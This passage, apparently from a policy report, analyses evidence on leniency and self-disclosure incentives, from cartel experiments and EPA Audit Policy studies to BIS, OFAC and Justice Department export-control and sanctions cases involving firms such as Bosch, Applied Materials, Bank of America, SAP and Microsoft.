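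Fewer cartels did not always mean lower prices, which are the real aim of antitrust law. Fines alone raised average prices above the level without enforcement. Some players reported partners who had cheated them, even though they had to pay the full fine themselves, and the threat of being reported helped cartels keep prices high. Leniency brought prices back down, but not below the level without enforcement, because the cartels that survived were more stable. Leniency deterred cartels in both experiments, but Hinloopen and Soetevent had found the surviving cartels less stable.

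The rewards are relevant to reports about others because a player who took one was informing on a partner. They lowered prices to the competitive level, and players formed most of the remaining cartels to collect the reward at their partner's expense. But Bigoni and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with single-round games found no extra deterrence from rewards. The informers in both experiments were also guilty, whereas a cloud provider that suspects a customer may be innocent.

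These games simplify price-fixing a great deal. In both experiments, each member of a cartel that had kept its agreement lost about one euro when fined, and players knew the exact chance of detection. They could exchange only price proposals, and this restriction may matter. In *Leniency Programs and the Design of Antitrust*, Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek (2020) let players talk freely and found that leniency had little effect, perhaps because players learned to trust each other by talking. *From overt to tacit collusion* (2008) objected that in earlier experiments illegal discussion was the only way to escape competitive prices. When players had other ways to keep prices up, leniency had adverse effects, with tacit collusion replacing open agreements.

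Leniency works in these games largely because each conspirator fears that another will confess first. An exporter whose screening software missed a name has no co-conspirator who might confess, but one whose sales manager and distributor forged the paperwork together is in a position more like a cartel member's.

### Cartels outside the laboratory

In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) looked for the same effects in every US cartel indictment and similar charge over a 20-year period that included a major revision of the leniency policy in 1993. Because the total number of cartels is unknown, Miller used a model to infer changes in it from the cartels that prosecutors found. A policy that makes cartels easier to detect should produce a burst of discoveries. If it also deters new cartels, there should later be fewer left to discover. The results were consistent with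 improvements in both detection and deterrence.

This is the best field evidence that leniency can prevent violations as well as reveal them. But it depends on the model and on a single change in policy, so anything else that affected cartels in the same years could have influenced the result. Bigoni and colleagues cite a similar analysis by Brenner (2009) that found no significant increase in deterrence after the European Union introduced its leniency program in 1996.

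### What companies disclosed to the Environmental Protection Agency

The best-studied self-reporting policy is the Audit Policy, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced in 1995. The EPA divides a fine into an economic part, which takes back what the company saved by breaking the law, and a punitive part. Under the 2000 version of the policy, the EPA waives the punitive part if the company finds the violation through systematic auditing, reports it within 21 days and corrects it within 60 days. If the company finds the violation some other way but meets the other conditions, the EPA reduces the punitive part by 75 percent. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm.

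By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA cited such numbers as proof of success. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) examined what the companies were disclosing by comparing 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations, with more than 18,000 ordinary EPA enforcement cases.

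Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations but only 17 percent of those the EPA found itself. The average fine, before any discount for disclosure, was $5,674 per disclosed violation and $17,800 in the EPA's own administrative cases. Disclosed violations also had lower average fines under nearly every law. About half of the EPA's own cases had no recorded fine, but Pfaff and Sanchirico reached the same conclusion when they counted the missing fines as zero.

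One possible explanation is the structure of the discount. Let F again be the fine, p the chance of detection, and x the punitive share of the fine. Legal costs aside, a company that discloses pays (1 − x)F, while one that stays silent has an expected cost of pF, so a company discloses when x is greater than 1 − p. The telephone company GTE, for example, had failed to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. The punitive part of its fine was $2.38 million, or 98 percent of the total, so disclosing paid off if the chance of detection was above about 2 percent. A factory that had saved $1 million by not installing a filter, and faced another $1 million in punitive fines, would disclose only if it put the chance above 50 percent.

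OFAC and BIS reduce the whole base penalty, not just a punitive part, so their discounts don't favor paperwork violations the way the EPA's policy does. The Justice Department's declination is closer to the EPA's policy because the company still gives up its profits from the crime, so disclosing a very profitable crime remains expensive.

Pfaff and Sanchirico considered other explanations too. Some companies may have confessed to small violations to distract the EPA from large ones, and reporting failures may be cheaper to find than leaks. Companies may also have found serious violations and corrected them without telling anyone. Pfaff and Sanchirico argue that such silent corrections could count as a regulatory success, and that the EPA need not require disclosure. It could instead reduce the fine whenever a company's own audit had helped the agency detect a violation. This argument is weaker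 for exports, because even if a company stops shipping to a forbidden buyer without telling BIS, the buyer keeps what it has already received.

The EPA eventually reached a similar view of its own program. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Is EPA's Get Out Jail Free Program Working* (2008), the agency acknowledged that many reported violations had been minor paperwork problems, although some serious cases had led to multimillion-dollar fines. In August 2008 the EPA announced new incentives for companies to audit recently acquired facilities, hoping to attract reports of violations that harmed health or the environment.

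### Whether inspections prompt disclosure

If companies disclose because they fear discovery, they should disclose more often when regulators are watching them. Short and Toffel (2008) tested this in *Coerced Confessions* with a comprehensive data set they built on the Audit Policy. They found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. The result fits the economic models, but it also limits how much an agency can save by relying on disclosure, because the agency has to keep inspecting to get the disclosures.

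*Corporate self-policing and the environment* reached the opposite conclusion, finding no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. It compared 551 companies that used the Audit Policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used it but that regulators had caught breaking environmental law. Large companies used the policy more than small ones, and mainly for reporting violations.

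The choice of comparison group may explain the conflict. Inspections are one of the main ways regulators catch violators, so companies that got caught had probably faced more inspections than a typical company. Disclosing companies could also have faced more inspections than a typical company, but not noticeably more than the companies that got caught. This makes the result of *Coerced Confessions* more persuasive, though neither study assigned inspections at random.

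Formal penalties may also discourage self-reporting in some settings. Pfarrer et al. studied more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, 170 of which had voluntarily restated their earnings, a way of admitting past accounting wrongdoing. Companies were more likely to restate under informal pressure from others in their industry, and less likely to do so in response to formal regulatory sanctions. One possible reason is that a restatement can bring shareholder lawsuits, which a regulator cannot waive. An exporter that discloses to BIS has a similar problem if the Justice Department may then prosecute.

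### Whether companies that disclose do better afterwards

A company that uses the Audit Policy also commits itself to regular auditing. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined whether this affected facilities' performance, measured by the number of accidental releases of toxic chemicals, for example from a ruptured tank. Among facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, they compared 688 that had disclosed violations with about 19,300 that had not. They matched facilities by industry and by their inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before the disclosure.

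Accidental releases fell by 20 percent after disclosure relative to the matched facilities, or by about 0.35 a year at facilities that had averaged 1.7. Most of the improvement was at facilities with no recent violations on record, where releases fell by 23 percent. At those with a worse record, the estimated fall was 7 percent, which could easily have been due to chance.

Regulators also inspected disclosing facilities 17 percent less often, although the EPA had never promised this. Regulators reduced inspections only for facilities with clean records, the same group that improved. In a later version of the article, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that disclosing firms had improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, so the lighter scrutiny seemed justified.

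Disclosure may not have caused the improvement. A new plant manager who takes safety seriously might both report old violations and replace old tanks, and matching facilities on their past records would not reveal this. The two groups had similar trends in accidents before the disclosures, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Even if disclosure only identifies careful companies, it is useful to an agency choosing whom to inspect. It seems much less useful for reforming companies with bad records.

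### Why a better compliance program can look worse

Evidence on compliance programs is less encouraging. Toffel and Short reviewed earlier research on companies that regulate themselves and found that most studies showed little connection between self-regulation and better compliance or performance. Programs with outside monitoring and certification did better in some studies. One study linked participation in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program to worse performance. A 2008 review of voluntary environmental programs, also cited by Toffel and Short, concluded that participants did not improve more than nonparticipants. Many of these programs were easy to join and had few consequences for members that ignored them, so the results mainly count against programs that exist only on paper.

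Researchers also have trouble measuring violations, because a good program finds more of them. Suppose an exporter makes 100 illegal shipments a year and discovers 10. It hires staff and buys better software, which cuts the illegal shipments to 60, and its new audits discover 30 of those. Real violations have fallen by 40 percent, but recorded violations have tripled. A researcher with only the company's records would conclude that the program had failed, and so might an agency that judged companies by how many violations they disclosed.

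Official enforcement records, by contrast, can overstate a program's effect. If regulators reward a company's program with fewer inspections, they will record fewer violations even if nothing has changed at the company. Accidental releases are a better measure because facilities above a certain size must report them every year, whether or not an inspector visits. But these releases are still self-reported, and a facility that has just committed to auditing might count them more carefully. In that case, the true improvement would be larger than 20 percent.

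Export control violations can be harder to detect than an accident such as a ruptured tank. The sale of a chip that is later diverted looks the same in the seller's records as a legal sale, and the chip may never turn up again. To find out whether compliance programs reduce such sales, researchers would need something like random audits of companies with and without programs, with investigators looking equally hard at both groups.

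### Applying the evidence to national-security offenses

The laboratory and field studies generally found that people and companies report violations when they fear that someone else will reveal them. In the experiments that someone is a partner, and in *Coerced Confessions* it is a regulator. The evidence on whether leniency prevents violations is less consistent. The cartel experiments mostly found that it does, and Miller's results support them. Research on the Audit Policy offers only indirect evidence, from accidents at facilities that had already disclosed violations.

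Confession is probably less common for national-security offenses than in these cases. The exporter's partner is often a foreign buyer that American prosecutors cannot easily reach, so it has little reason to confess before the exporter does. The buyer may also be a state that helps hide the transaction. A BIS agent may need a foreign government's permission to see where a machine has gone, whereas an EPA inspector can visit a factory.

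The Audit Policy also excludes violations that may cause serious harm, so its record cannot show whether leniency would prompt disclosure of the offenses that matter most for national security. The NSD has too few cases to study statistically. It had only four public resolutions in the ten years before its policy changed in 2026, whereas Toffel and Short had 688 disclosing facilities to study.

Foreign bribery is more like sanctions evasion than pollution is, since it is usually deliberate, crosses borders and can be prosecuted by the same department. In 2016 several senior US officials repeated that companies that reported their own violations received lower criminal penalties and lighter monitoring. But A&O Shearman's *Government Regulators Reiterate Benefits of Voluntary Self-Reporting of Violations* (2016) noted that the officials cited no specific empirical evidence that companies fared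 worse by staying silent, and suggested that they might be responding to growing skepticism.

The claim is hard to test with published cases. If prosecutors quietly close the mildest cases that companies disclose, only the more serious ones appear in the public record. Comparing those with undisclosed cases of mixed severity would make the discount look smaller than it was. The discount could instead look larger than it was if companies disclosed mainly minor bribes, as they had disclosed mainly minor environmental violations.

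### Official counts of export disclosures

BIS has published some figures comparing disclosures before and after its policy changes. It introduced the fast track for minor violations in June 2022. In April 2023, in a statement carried by the trade newsletter WTTL, BIS acknowledged that it had seen no material change in the number of disclosures. This suggests that paperwork was not the main reason companies hadn't disclosed violations. However, the fast track was also meant to save BIS time, which it could do without attracting more reports.

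BIS announced its tougher line on deliberate nondisclosure and its credit for tips about others in the same statement. WTTL's *BIS Outlines Export Enforcement Priorities* says Axelrod reported 80 percent more disclosures of potentially serious violations and a third more tips than in the same period a year earlier. According to BDO's *BIS Announces Enhancements to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Program*, he gave these figures in a January 2024 speech, and they cover the period since the April 2023 announcement.

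By September 2024 the increases were much smaller. WTTL's *Voluntary Self Disclosure Changes Codified* reported that significant disclosures rose nearly 30 percent and tips with actionable leads rose nearly 20 percent in the twelve months after the policies, compared with the twelve months before.

The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile if both start in April 2023. Suppose BIS had received 100 serious disclosures in the previous year, spread evenly. An 80 percent increase over the first nine months would raise the count for those months from 75 to 135. A 30 percent increase over the whole year would give only 130. BIS may have used different starting dates, since it had announced its policies in stages from 2022, or it may have classified the cases differently. The difference in tips is easier to explain, because the later figure includes only tips that produced actionable leads.

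Even the lower figure does not show that the threat of a higher penalty caused the increase. The United States had greatly expanded its controls on exports to Russia and China since 2022, so companies had more rules they could violate. Companies may also have started labeling borderline violations "significant" after BIS warned them about hiding significant ones. A percentage is also hard to interpret without the underlying count, since an 80 percent rise could mean 8 more disclosures or 800.

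The timing does fit the models. Making disclosure easier had no visible effect, but reports of serious violations rose after BIS made it riskier to stay silent. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Disclosure Policy Changes Viewed as Helpful but Questions Remain* (2024), Pearce, a former official who now advises exporters, attributed the increase to a lower tolerance for risk among companies whose transactions had gone wrong. But Pearce knew of few large organizations that took the risk of not disclosing. If that is right, large companies were mostly disclosing already, and the new policy could change the behavior of smaller ones more.

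BIS penalties have risen sharply since 2024. If companies respond to enforcement as *Coerced Confessions* suggests, disclosures should rise too, but a count would be informative only if it separated serious violations from minor ones. A 2026 notice summarized in PolicyRisk's *Report Export Rule Breakers* estimates that 660 people and companies report export violations each year. This figure is part of an estimate of the paperwork burden, not a count of disclosures received.

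Most disclosures do not lead to a fine. Pearce said that the vast majority end in warning letters, and the law firm Troutman notes that BIS has said nearly all past disclosures ended in a warning letter or no action. Companies that disclosed and still paid a penalty are therefore a small and unusual group, and their violations were probably more serious than most.

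## What companies that disclosed and companies that did not have paid

US agencies usually publish a case only when it ends in a penalty or a formal agreement, so the public record covers a small minority of violations. It still shows what some companies paid after reporting themselves and what others paid after an agency caught them. The record of criminal cases is very short. Between 2024 and 2026, the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) publicly declined to prosecute four organizations that had reported themselves.

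### The four declinations

A salesperson at MilliporeSigma, which sells biochemicals to laboratories, helped a buyer in Florida get large discounts by placing orders in the name of a university laboratory. A worker in the university's stockroom gave the goods to the buyer, who shipped them to China with false export papers. The company grew suspicious of the orders and hired outside lawyers. It reported the matter to the NSD a week later, well before the lawyers had finished investigating. The NSD declined to prosecute the company in May 2024, and MilliporeSigma paid nothing because prosecutors concluded that it had made no unlawful gain. The salesperson and the buyer pleaded guilty.

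Between 2017 and 2020, an administrator at the Universities Space Research Association, which does research for NASA, secretly sold US Army flight-control software to Beihang University in Beijing. Beihang is on BIS's Entity List, a list of foreign parties that exporters generally may not supply without a license. When NASA began asking about software sales to China, the administrator lied at first but later confessed to the association's lawyers. The association told the NSD within days. Prosecutors declined to charge the association in 2025, and it paid no fine and surrendered no profits, although it had reimbursed the government for part of the administrator's salary. They treated its report as voluntary, even though NASA's questions may have left it little chance of staying silent.

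White Deer, a private equity firm, bought the Texas company Unicat in 2020. Unicat had been selling chemical catalysts to customers in Iran, Venezuela, Syria and Cuba, and its chief executive had hidden this from White Deer. In mid-2021 a new chief executive found and canceled a pending Iranian order, and the companies reported to the NSD about a month later. White Deer received its declination in June 2025 and paid no penalty of its own. Unicat got a non-prosecution agreement and forfeited about $3.3 million to the Justice Department. It also settled with OFAC for about $3.9 million and with BIS for about $391,000, though the agencies credited some of these payments against each other. As Unicat's owner, White Deer presumably bore part of the cost.

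The record on Bosch is much more detailed. In August 2020 BIS began to require a license for some foreign-made goods sold to Huawei if the factory used certain equipment based on American technology. BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) describes how a compliance employee in Germany confused this rule with another, which depends on how much American content a product contains, and told Bosch's sensor subsidiary that it needed no license. Bosch had more than 400,000 employees, but only one person in the United States worked mainly on American export controls.

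Suppliers tried to correct the mistake. In September 2020 one of them warned the subsidiary that its sensors probably fell under the new rule. The subsidiary replied that it was complying, the supplier explained why that answer did not address the warning, and nobody at Bosch followed up. In 2023 another manufacturer refused to let its chips go into products for Huawei and mentioned a $300 million penalty BIS had just imposed on the disk-drive maker Seagate. The subsidiary's managing director concluded that this manufacturer was an unsuitable supplier. By September 2024 Bosch had sold Huawei about $72.4 million of sensors and software without a license.

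Bosch disclosed the problem to the NSD and BIS while it was still investigating, though the declination letter from the Justice Department (2026) gives no date for the discovery or the disclosure. Bosch then added 66 people to its trade compliance staff. It agreed to give up the roughly $11.4 million in profit it had made on the sales, and BIS imposed a penalty of $36,184,680. The Justice Department counted $7,829,069 of the BIS penalty toward the surrendered profits, and BIS counted the remaining $3,601,029 of the profits toward its penalty. Bosch therefore paid $36.2 million in total, the same amount it would have paid if BIS had acted alone.

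The letter also records Bosch's view that its mistakes were not willful, so prosecutors may have given up a case they would have struggled to win. MilliporeSigma and the research association were largely victims of their own employees, and White Deer had bought a business whose history it did not know. Unicat is the closest example of a company that came forward after its leaders knowingly broke the law, and it did not get a declination. None of the four declinations shows how prosecutors would treat an ordinary company whose senior managers had approved an illegal sale.

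### Seven civil penalties side by side

Civil cases are more numerous and easier to compare, because the penalty can be set against the value of the transactions.

| Company, agency and year | Value of transactions | Disclosed? | Egregious? | Civil penalty | Penalty as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries (BIS, 2024) | About $17.1 million | Yes | No finding announced | $500,000 | 3% |
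| Exyte (BIS, 2025) | $2,850,030 | Yes | No finding announced | $1,500,000 | 53% |
| Teledyne FLIR (BIS, 2026) | Not stated | Yes, for most charges | No finding announced | $1,000,000 | Unknown |
| Bosch (BIS, 2026) | $72,369,361 | Yes | No finding announced | $36,184,680 | 50% |
| Bank of America (OFAC, 2026) | $14,834,082 | 62 of 475 violations | No | $11,662,930 | 79% |
| GVA Capital (OFAC, 2025) | About $107 million, inferred from the penalty | No | Yes | $215,988,868 | About 200% |
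| Applied Materials (BIS, 2026) | $126,250,150 | None mentioned | No finding announced | $252,500,300 | 200% |

Companies that disclosed paid a smaller share of the value of their transactions than those that did not, but their shares varied widely. GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, sent 74 shipments of semiconductor wafers to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese firm on the Entity List that was packaging and testing chips for one of GlobalFoundries' customers. According to BIS (2024), GlobalFoundries knew that such shipments needed a license, but a data-entry error kept SJ Semiconductor out of its screening system. BIS significantly reduced the penalty because GlobalFoundries disclosed the shipments and cooperated.

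Exyte, a German engineering company, was helping to build a factory for an Entity List subsidiary of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Exyte's Shanghai office arranged for Chinese distributors to deliver flowmeters, pressure gauges and similar equipment to the site. In its *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, BIS accepted that the office did not realize that a delivery within China could need an American license, and blamed inadequate compliance controls.

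Teledyne FLIR, which makes thermal cameras, settled 19 charges. BIS's *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC* begins with cameras made in Sweden and sold to China. The company had undervalued their American components and wrongly concluded that US rules did not cover the cameras. It discovered the error in 2018 and disclosed it. Eight later charges concern shipments to a Hong Kong address that BIS had added to the Entity List in June 2024. The company had asked its software vendor whether the screening would cover such addresses, and the vendor replied that it was working on it. An employee noticed an alert in February 2025, and the company disclosed the shipments soon afterwards.

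One of the remaining charges is for evasion, because FLIR and a Chinese drone maker had agreed on a fee partly to keep the American share of a camera's value below 25 percent, the level at which US controls apply. The order does not mention FLIR disclosing this fee. The 19 charges carried a combined maximum penalty of at least $7 million, so $1 million was fairly lenient for a case that included deliberate conduct. But the company waited more than seven years for a settlement over the error it had found in 2018.

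### Applied Materials and Bosch compared

BIS (2026) described its penalty against Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, as the second highest in the agency's history and the maximum the law allows. Under BIS guidelines, the base penalty reaches the statutory maximum only in an egregious case that the company did not disclose. BIS also mentioned no disclosure when it announced the penalty, so Applied Materials almost certainly did not report itself.

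Applied Materials and Bosch each sold to a major Chinese customer on the Entity List because their compliance staff had misunderstood the law. Both companies' software blocked the customer's orders, but employees could release them by hand. Yet Applied Materials paid twice the value of its sales and Bosch paid half, a fourfold difference relative to sales. Disclosure halves the maximum base penalty, so it can explain only a factor of two. The rest probably reflects how seriously BIS viewed the conduct.

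BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* gives good reasons for that. In September 2020 BIS told the company in a letter that it needed a license to send certain equipment to SMIC. The next day a manager urged colleagues to go into "hyper drive" on a plan to finish the machines in South Korea. The company was also applying for licenses, but it feared that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors before the licenses arrived. It set up a separate assembly process for SMIC alone, on the mistaken theory that work done in Korea made the machines foreign. The goods were also more sensitive than Bosch's, because they were for making chips, while Bosch's sensors went into consumer products and cars.

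Applied Materials had a far stronger program for complying with these rules than Bosch did. BIS described the program as tailored to the company's risks, and the company had applied for more than 1,100 export licenses. BIS judged that Bosch's program contributed directly to its violations. Yet Applied Materials paid four times as much as Bosch relative to its sales. BIS may still give credit for compliance, since Applied Materials' worse conduct may have outweighed it, but the company's large program did not spare it the maximum penalty. The settlement also requires Applied Materials to audit its exports to China twice, and BIS can bar it from exporting for three years if it fails to complete the audits or pay the penalty.

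### What disclosure would have saved

OFAC's cases allow a more exact calculation because its formula is more rigid. OFAC (2025) found that GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, knowingly managed an investment for the sanctioned Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov from 2018 to 2021. OFAC's *Counter Terrorism Designations* (2025), which announced the penalty along with unrelated actions, confirms that the case was egregious and that GVA had not disclosed it. The law firm Willkie (2025) divides the penalty into $214,000,000 for the sanctions violations and $1,988,868 for failing to hand over records that OFAC had demanded.

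GVA's $214 million penalty was the statutory maximum. If GVA had made a qualifying disclosure, OFAC would have started from half of that, $107 million, even if it had still considered the conduct egregious. GVA might also have avoided the penalty for withholding records, and it could have asked for credit for cooperation. But disclosing would have given the government evidence of deliberate conduct, which prosecutors could have used.

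Bank of America's case is less dramatic but probably more typical of a large company. In October 2026 the Treasury Department's *U.S. Treasury Announces Record Enforcement Actions Against Bank of America* put the total penalties at more than $1.21 billion, almost all of it for failures other than sanctions violations. MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures* lists a $1.2 billion penalty from Treasury's anti-money-laundering agency and a separate, much smaller settlement with OFAC.

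Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026) explains how OFAC reached the settlement amount. Most of the 475 violations were payments for which the bank's own software, using an outdated directory, chose sanctioned banks as intermediaries. The bank learned of this in March 2022 and repeatedly told OFAC it was investigating, but it did not find the full extent of the problem until OFAC sent a subpoena in January 2025. OFAC counted 62 violations as voluntarily disclosed and 413 as not. The settlement equals the base penalty, so the bank got no reduction for cooperating or for fixing its systems.

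If the bank had properly disclosed everything, the base penalty would have been at most $7,417,041, half the total value of the transactions. The bank would have saved at least $4.2 million, and probably more, because OFAC also caps the base for each large transaction. Good cooperation might then have lowered the penalty further. These sums are trivial for a bank of this size. Reviewing years of payments may well have cost more than it would have saved, which could help explain why the bank did only one narrow review.

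The same case shows how disclosure can lower the base penalty for small violations. In February 2025 the bank's list of sanctioned parties failed to update, and the bank processed 26 payments worth $146,543 for a newly sanctioned shipping company. Because the bank disclosed the payments, they added about $73,000 to the base penalty. Without disclosure, they would have added $260,000 if every payment was close to the average of about $5,600.

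### Why these cases cannot show what disclosure caused

The companies that paid 3 percent and 200 percent of transaction value did different things, so the gap between their penalties does not measure the reward for disclosure. IPI Partners, a second investment firm that managed money for Kerimov, also failed to disclose it. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), it settled with OFAC for $11.5 million because OFAC did not consider the case egregious. GVA paid almost 19 times as much for serving the same oligarch, and disclosure explains none of that difference because neither firm disclosed. GVA knew about the sanctions and failed to comply with a subpoena for more than two years.

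Companies may also disclose mainly their less serious violations, as they did with pollution. If so, companies that disclosed would tend to pay less even if disclosure earned no credit.

In March 2026 OFAC settled with TradeStation, an online broker, for $1,110,661 over 481 violations, which TradeStation had disclosed and OFAC did not consider egregious. Bank of America paid more than ten times as much for almost the same number of violations. The violation counts are little help in judging how much of that difference came from disclosure, because a single violation can be a payment of $50 or $500,000.

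The "not disclosed" category also includes companies that reported their violations too late. Mondaq describes the $1.72 million settlement with IMG, a school that had enrolled the children of two sanctioned people. IMG reported itself, but the report did not count because OFAC had already begun to investigate. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for July 24, 2014* (2014) records an earlier settlement of $16,562,700 with Bank of America, whose reports did not qualify because OFAC already knew of similar violations. A comparison of the two official categories is therefore partly a comparison of early and late reports, and is less informative about companies that never reported.

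The cases missing from the record create a bigger problem. Suppose that 200 companies each find a similar violation. A hundred disclose it, and the agency fines five of them $2 million each and sends the rest a letter. The other hundred stay silent, and the agency catches ten and fines them $4 million each. In the published cases, the companies that disclosed paid half as much. Across all 200 companies, disclosure cut the average cost by three quarters, from $400,000 to $100,000, because the companies that disclosed were also fined half as often.

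If the agency instead catches only one of the silent companies, the published penalties are still $2 million with disclosure and $4 million without it, but silent companies now pay $40,000 on average, so silence is cheaper. A company deciding whether to disclose needs to know how many violations the government never finds, and it can't learn that from settlements.

The agencies' explanations also deserve some caution. When BIS announced the GlobalFoundries settlement, its head of export investigations called the lower penalty "the main incentive" of its disclosure policies. That statement was probably sincere, but an agency that wants more disclosures has reason to emphasize the reward. BIS could provide much better evidence by publishing anonymized data on all the disclosures it receives, including the value of the transactions, the outcome and how long the case took.

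### Fines for disclosers in sensitive cases

Exyte reported its own violations, had not understood that it needed a license, and dealt only in goods that BIS designates EAR99, which are not on the control list and usually need a license only because of who will receive them or how they will be used. BIS guidelines limit the base penalty in an ordinary disclosed case to half the value of the goods, which here is $1,425,015. Exyte still paid about $75,000 more than that, so BIS must either have raised the base for aggravating factors or treated the case as egregious.

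Arnold & Porter (2026) still see some benefit in Exyte's disclosure. They compare the penalty with a statutory maximum of $5,700,060 and add that reporting probably helped Exyte keep its export privileges. Their maximum is twice the total value of the goods, but the law sets the limit separately for each violation, and most of Exyte's 13 transfers were small enough for the fixed limit of $374,474 to apply instead. The 13 limits add up to about $8.4 million, which makes the outcome look somewhat better for Exyte.

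Troutman places Exyte in a small group of companies that disclosed and were fined anyway, most of them in cases involving semiconductors and either Russia or listed Chinese companies. Integra Technologies, also in the group, paid $3.3 million in December 2024 after disclosing $6.67 million of shipments of transistors and related products to Russian users. Its penalty was almost exactly half the value of the shipments, as in Bosch's case, while GlobalFoundries paid only 3 percent.

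Exyte would have paid about $83,000 if BIS had fined it at the same rate as GlobalFoundries. Both companies disclosed unintended dealings with firms related to SMIC. Exyte's rate may have been higher because it had no adequate controls for deliveries within China, while GlobalFoundries had a screening system that failed because of a typing mistake. If so, this is one of the few signs in the published cases that a compliance program lowers a penalty. But the leadership of BIS also changed between the two settlements, and the new officials had promised higher fines.

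A third case involving SMIC supports the view that the customer matters a great deal. Coastal, an American manufacturer, sold $400,088 of brushes and related products for chip factories to two SMIC subsidiaries. Arnold & Porter (2026) report a penalty of $1.7 million, more than four times the value of the sales, although BIS suspended at least part of it. The goods were again EAR99 items. Coastal either had no formal export compliance procedures or was unaware of the license requirement.

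When BIS (2026) announced the Bosch settlement, it called the case both a warning and an example of the benefits of coming forward. Both can be true, because Bosch might have paid $72 million or more if BIS had found the sales first. But penalties on this scale weaken the incentive to report. If a company in Exyte's position expected to pay $1.5 million after disclosing, and $2.85 million, the full value of the goods, if BIS found out some other way, it would expect to save money by disclosing only if it put the chance of detection above 53 percent, ignoring legal costs. If it expected only a warning letter after disclosing, almost any chance of detection would make disclosure worthwhile.

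Troutman warns that companies may become more inclined to handle violations internally if BIS penalizes disclosures more aggressively. The risk is greatest where BIS most wants information, such as who uses advanced chips. A data center that discovers it has been serving a Chinese-headquartered company without the necessary license should expect BIS to treat its disclosure more like Exyte's than like the disclosure of a routine paperwork error.

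## Sanctions and export cases against software and cloud companies

Software and cloud companies often never meet their customers because they sell through resellers and deliver over the internet. They may learn a user's location only from the user's IP address, which identifies an internet connection and usually reveals its country. Between 2020 and 2023, Amazon, SAP and Microsoft each settled with OFAC after disclosing that they had served sanctioned customers. These settlements are the closest available evidence of how sellers of remote services respond to leniency, although they mostly involved software and retail goods rather than rented computing power.

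### SAP

Customers of SAP, a German maker of business software, downloaded programs and updates from its servers or from those of an American delivery company. According to SAP's agreement with the Justice Department (2021), users in Iran made 25,354 downloads between 2010 and 2017. Of these, 24,634 went to 14 Iranian-controlled front companies, which had bought the software through resellers in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia. The other 720 went to 31 customers, mostly multinational companies with legitimate business elsewhere. About 2,360 people in Iran also used SAP's cloud services.

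In 2006 SAP's internal auditors warned that the company did not check which country a download was going to, and recommended a tool to do so. They found gaps again in 2007, 2010 and 2014, and the executive board learned of the problem in 2010. The company that delivered the downloads had been able to block users by location for years but did so only intermittently. SAP began blocking downloads to sanctioned countries in July 2015.

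Blocking did not stop the front companies. BIS's *Order Relating to SAP SE* describes how some of them made their downloads appear to come from countries not under sanctions. The largest sale on BIS's list, a $1.35 million software license, dates from September 2016, more than a year after the blocking began. To prevent that sale, SAP would have had to find out who was behind the buyer. Whistleblowers had reported such sales since 2011, and some resellers advertised their Iranian business on their websites, but SAP did not inspect the resellers until late 2017.

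Starting in 2011, SAP bought several American cloud companies. Its reviews before and after the purchases found that they generally lacked proper sanctions controls, and OFAC (2021) noted that some had none. SAP let them continue as separate businesses and relied on a small export-control team in the United States to supervise them. The team had too few resources and too little authority, and some of the cloud companies saw no need for sanctions compliance. SAP did not properly address these gaps until September 2017, when it disclosed the violations to the NSD and OFAC. It reported to BIS in January 2018.

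SAP then spent more than $27 million on compliance. It deactivated thousands of Iranian users' cloud accounts, automated the screening of its cloud customers against sanctions lists, and hired about 15 specialists. It also had an outside auditor review resellers' proposed sales. SAP began requiring its export-control team to be involved before it bought a company, and requiring newly acquired companies to adopt location blocking.

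Prosecutors gave SAP full credit for disclosing, cooperating and fixing its program. They signed a non-prosecution agreement under which SAP gave up the $5.14 million it had earned from the violations, with no further criminal penalty and no monitor. BIS imposed a $3.29 million penalty and required three audits. OFAC set a penalty of $2,132,174 but treated it as paid through the larger sums SAP owed the other two agencies. SAP paid about $8.4 million in all, less than a third of what it spent on compliance.

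The SAP case was the first resolved under the NSD's disclosure policy. In the Justice Department's *SAP Admits to Thousands of Illegal Exports of its Software Products*, John Demers, then head of the NSD, said there was "a clear benefit to coming to the Department before they get caught." But SAP came forward two years before the policy offered a presumption of a non-prosecution agreement, so that offer could not have prompted its disclosure, though it may have hoped for leniency.

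OFAC's penalty covered the cloud subscriptions, while BIS's covered only the downloaded software. Dechert's *U.S. Government Targets Foreign Cloud and Software Service Provider* explains that OFAC's authority over dealings with Iran extends to services such as cloud platforms, while BIS's does not. BIS still had limited power over remote access when it issued its November 2026 rule on advanced chips.

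### Microsoft

Microsoft's main problem was that it often did not know who its customers were. OFAC (2023) counted 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019, worth about $12.1 million. Of these violations, 1,252 involved the sanctions on Russia and Crimea. In Russia, Microsoft's local subsidiary helped negotiate bulk sales, its Irish subsidiary billed a reseller, and the reseller billed the customer. Microsoft did not always obtain complete or accurate information about that customer, even though its servers continued to activate and update the software.

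Microsoft's screening also failed in some cases where the reseller had identified the customer. Microsoft kept names, addresses and tax numbers in different databases and did not combine them when screening customers. It missed companies that were not on OFAC's list but belonged to someone who was. It also missed sanctioned parties' names written in Cyrillic or Chinese, although many customers in Russia and China gave their details in those scripts. Microsoft was sometimes slow to recheck existing customers after OFAC changed its list.

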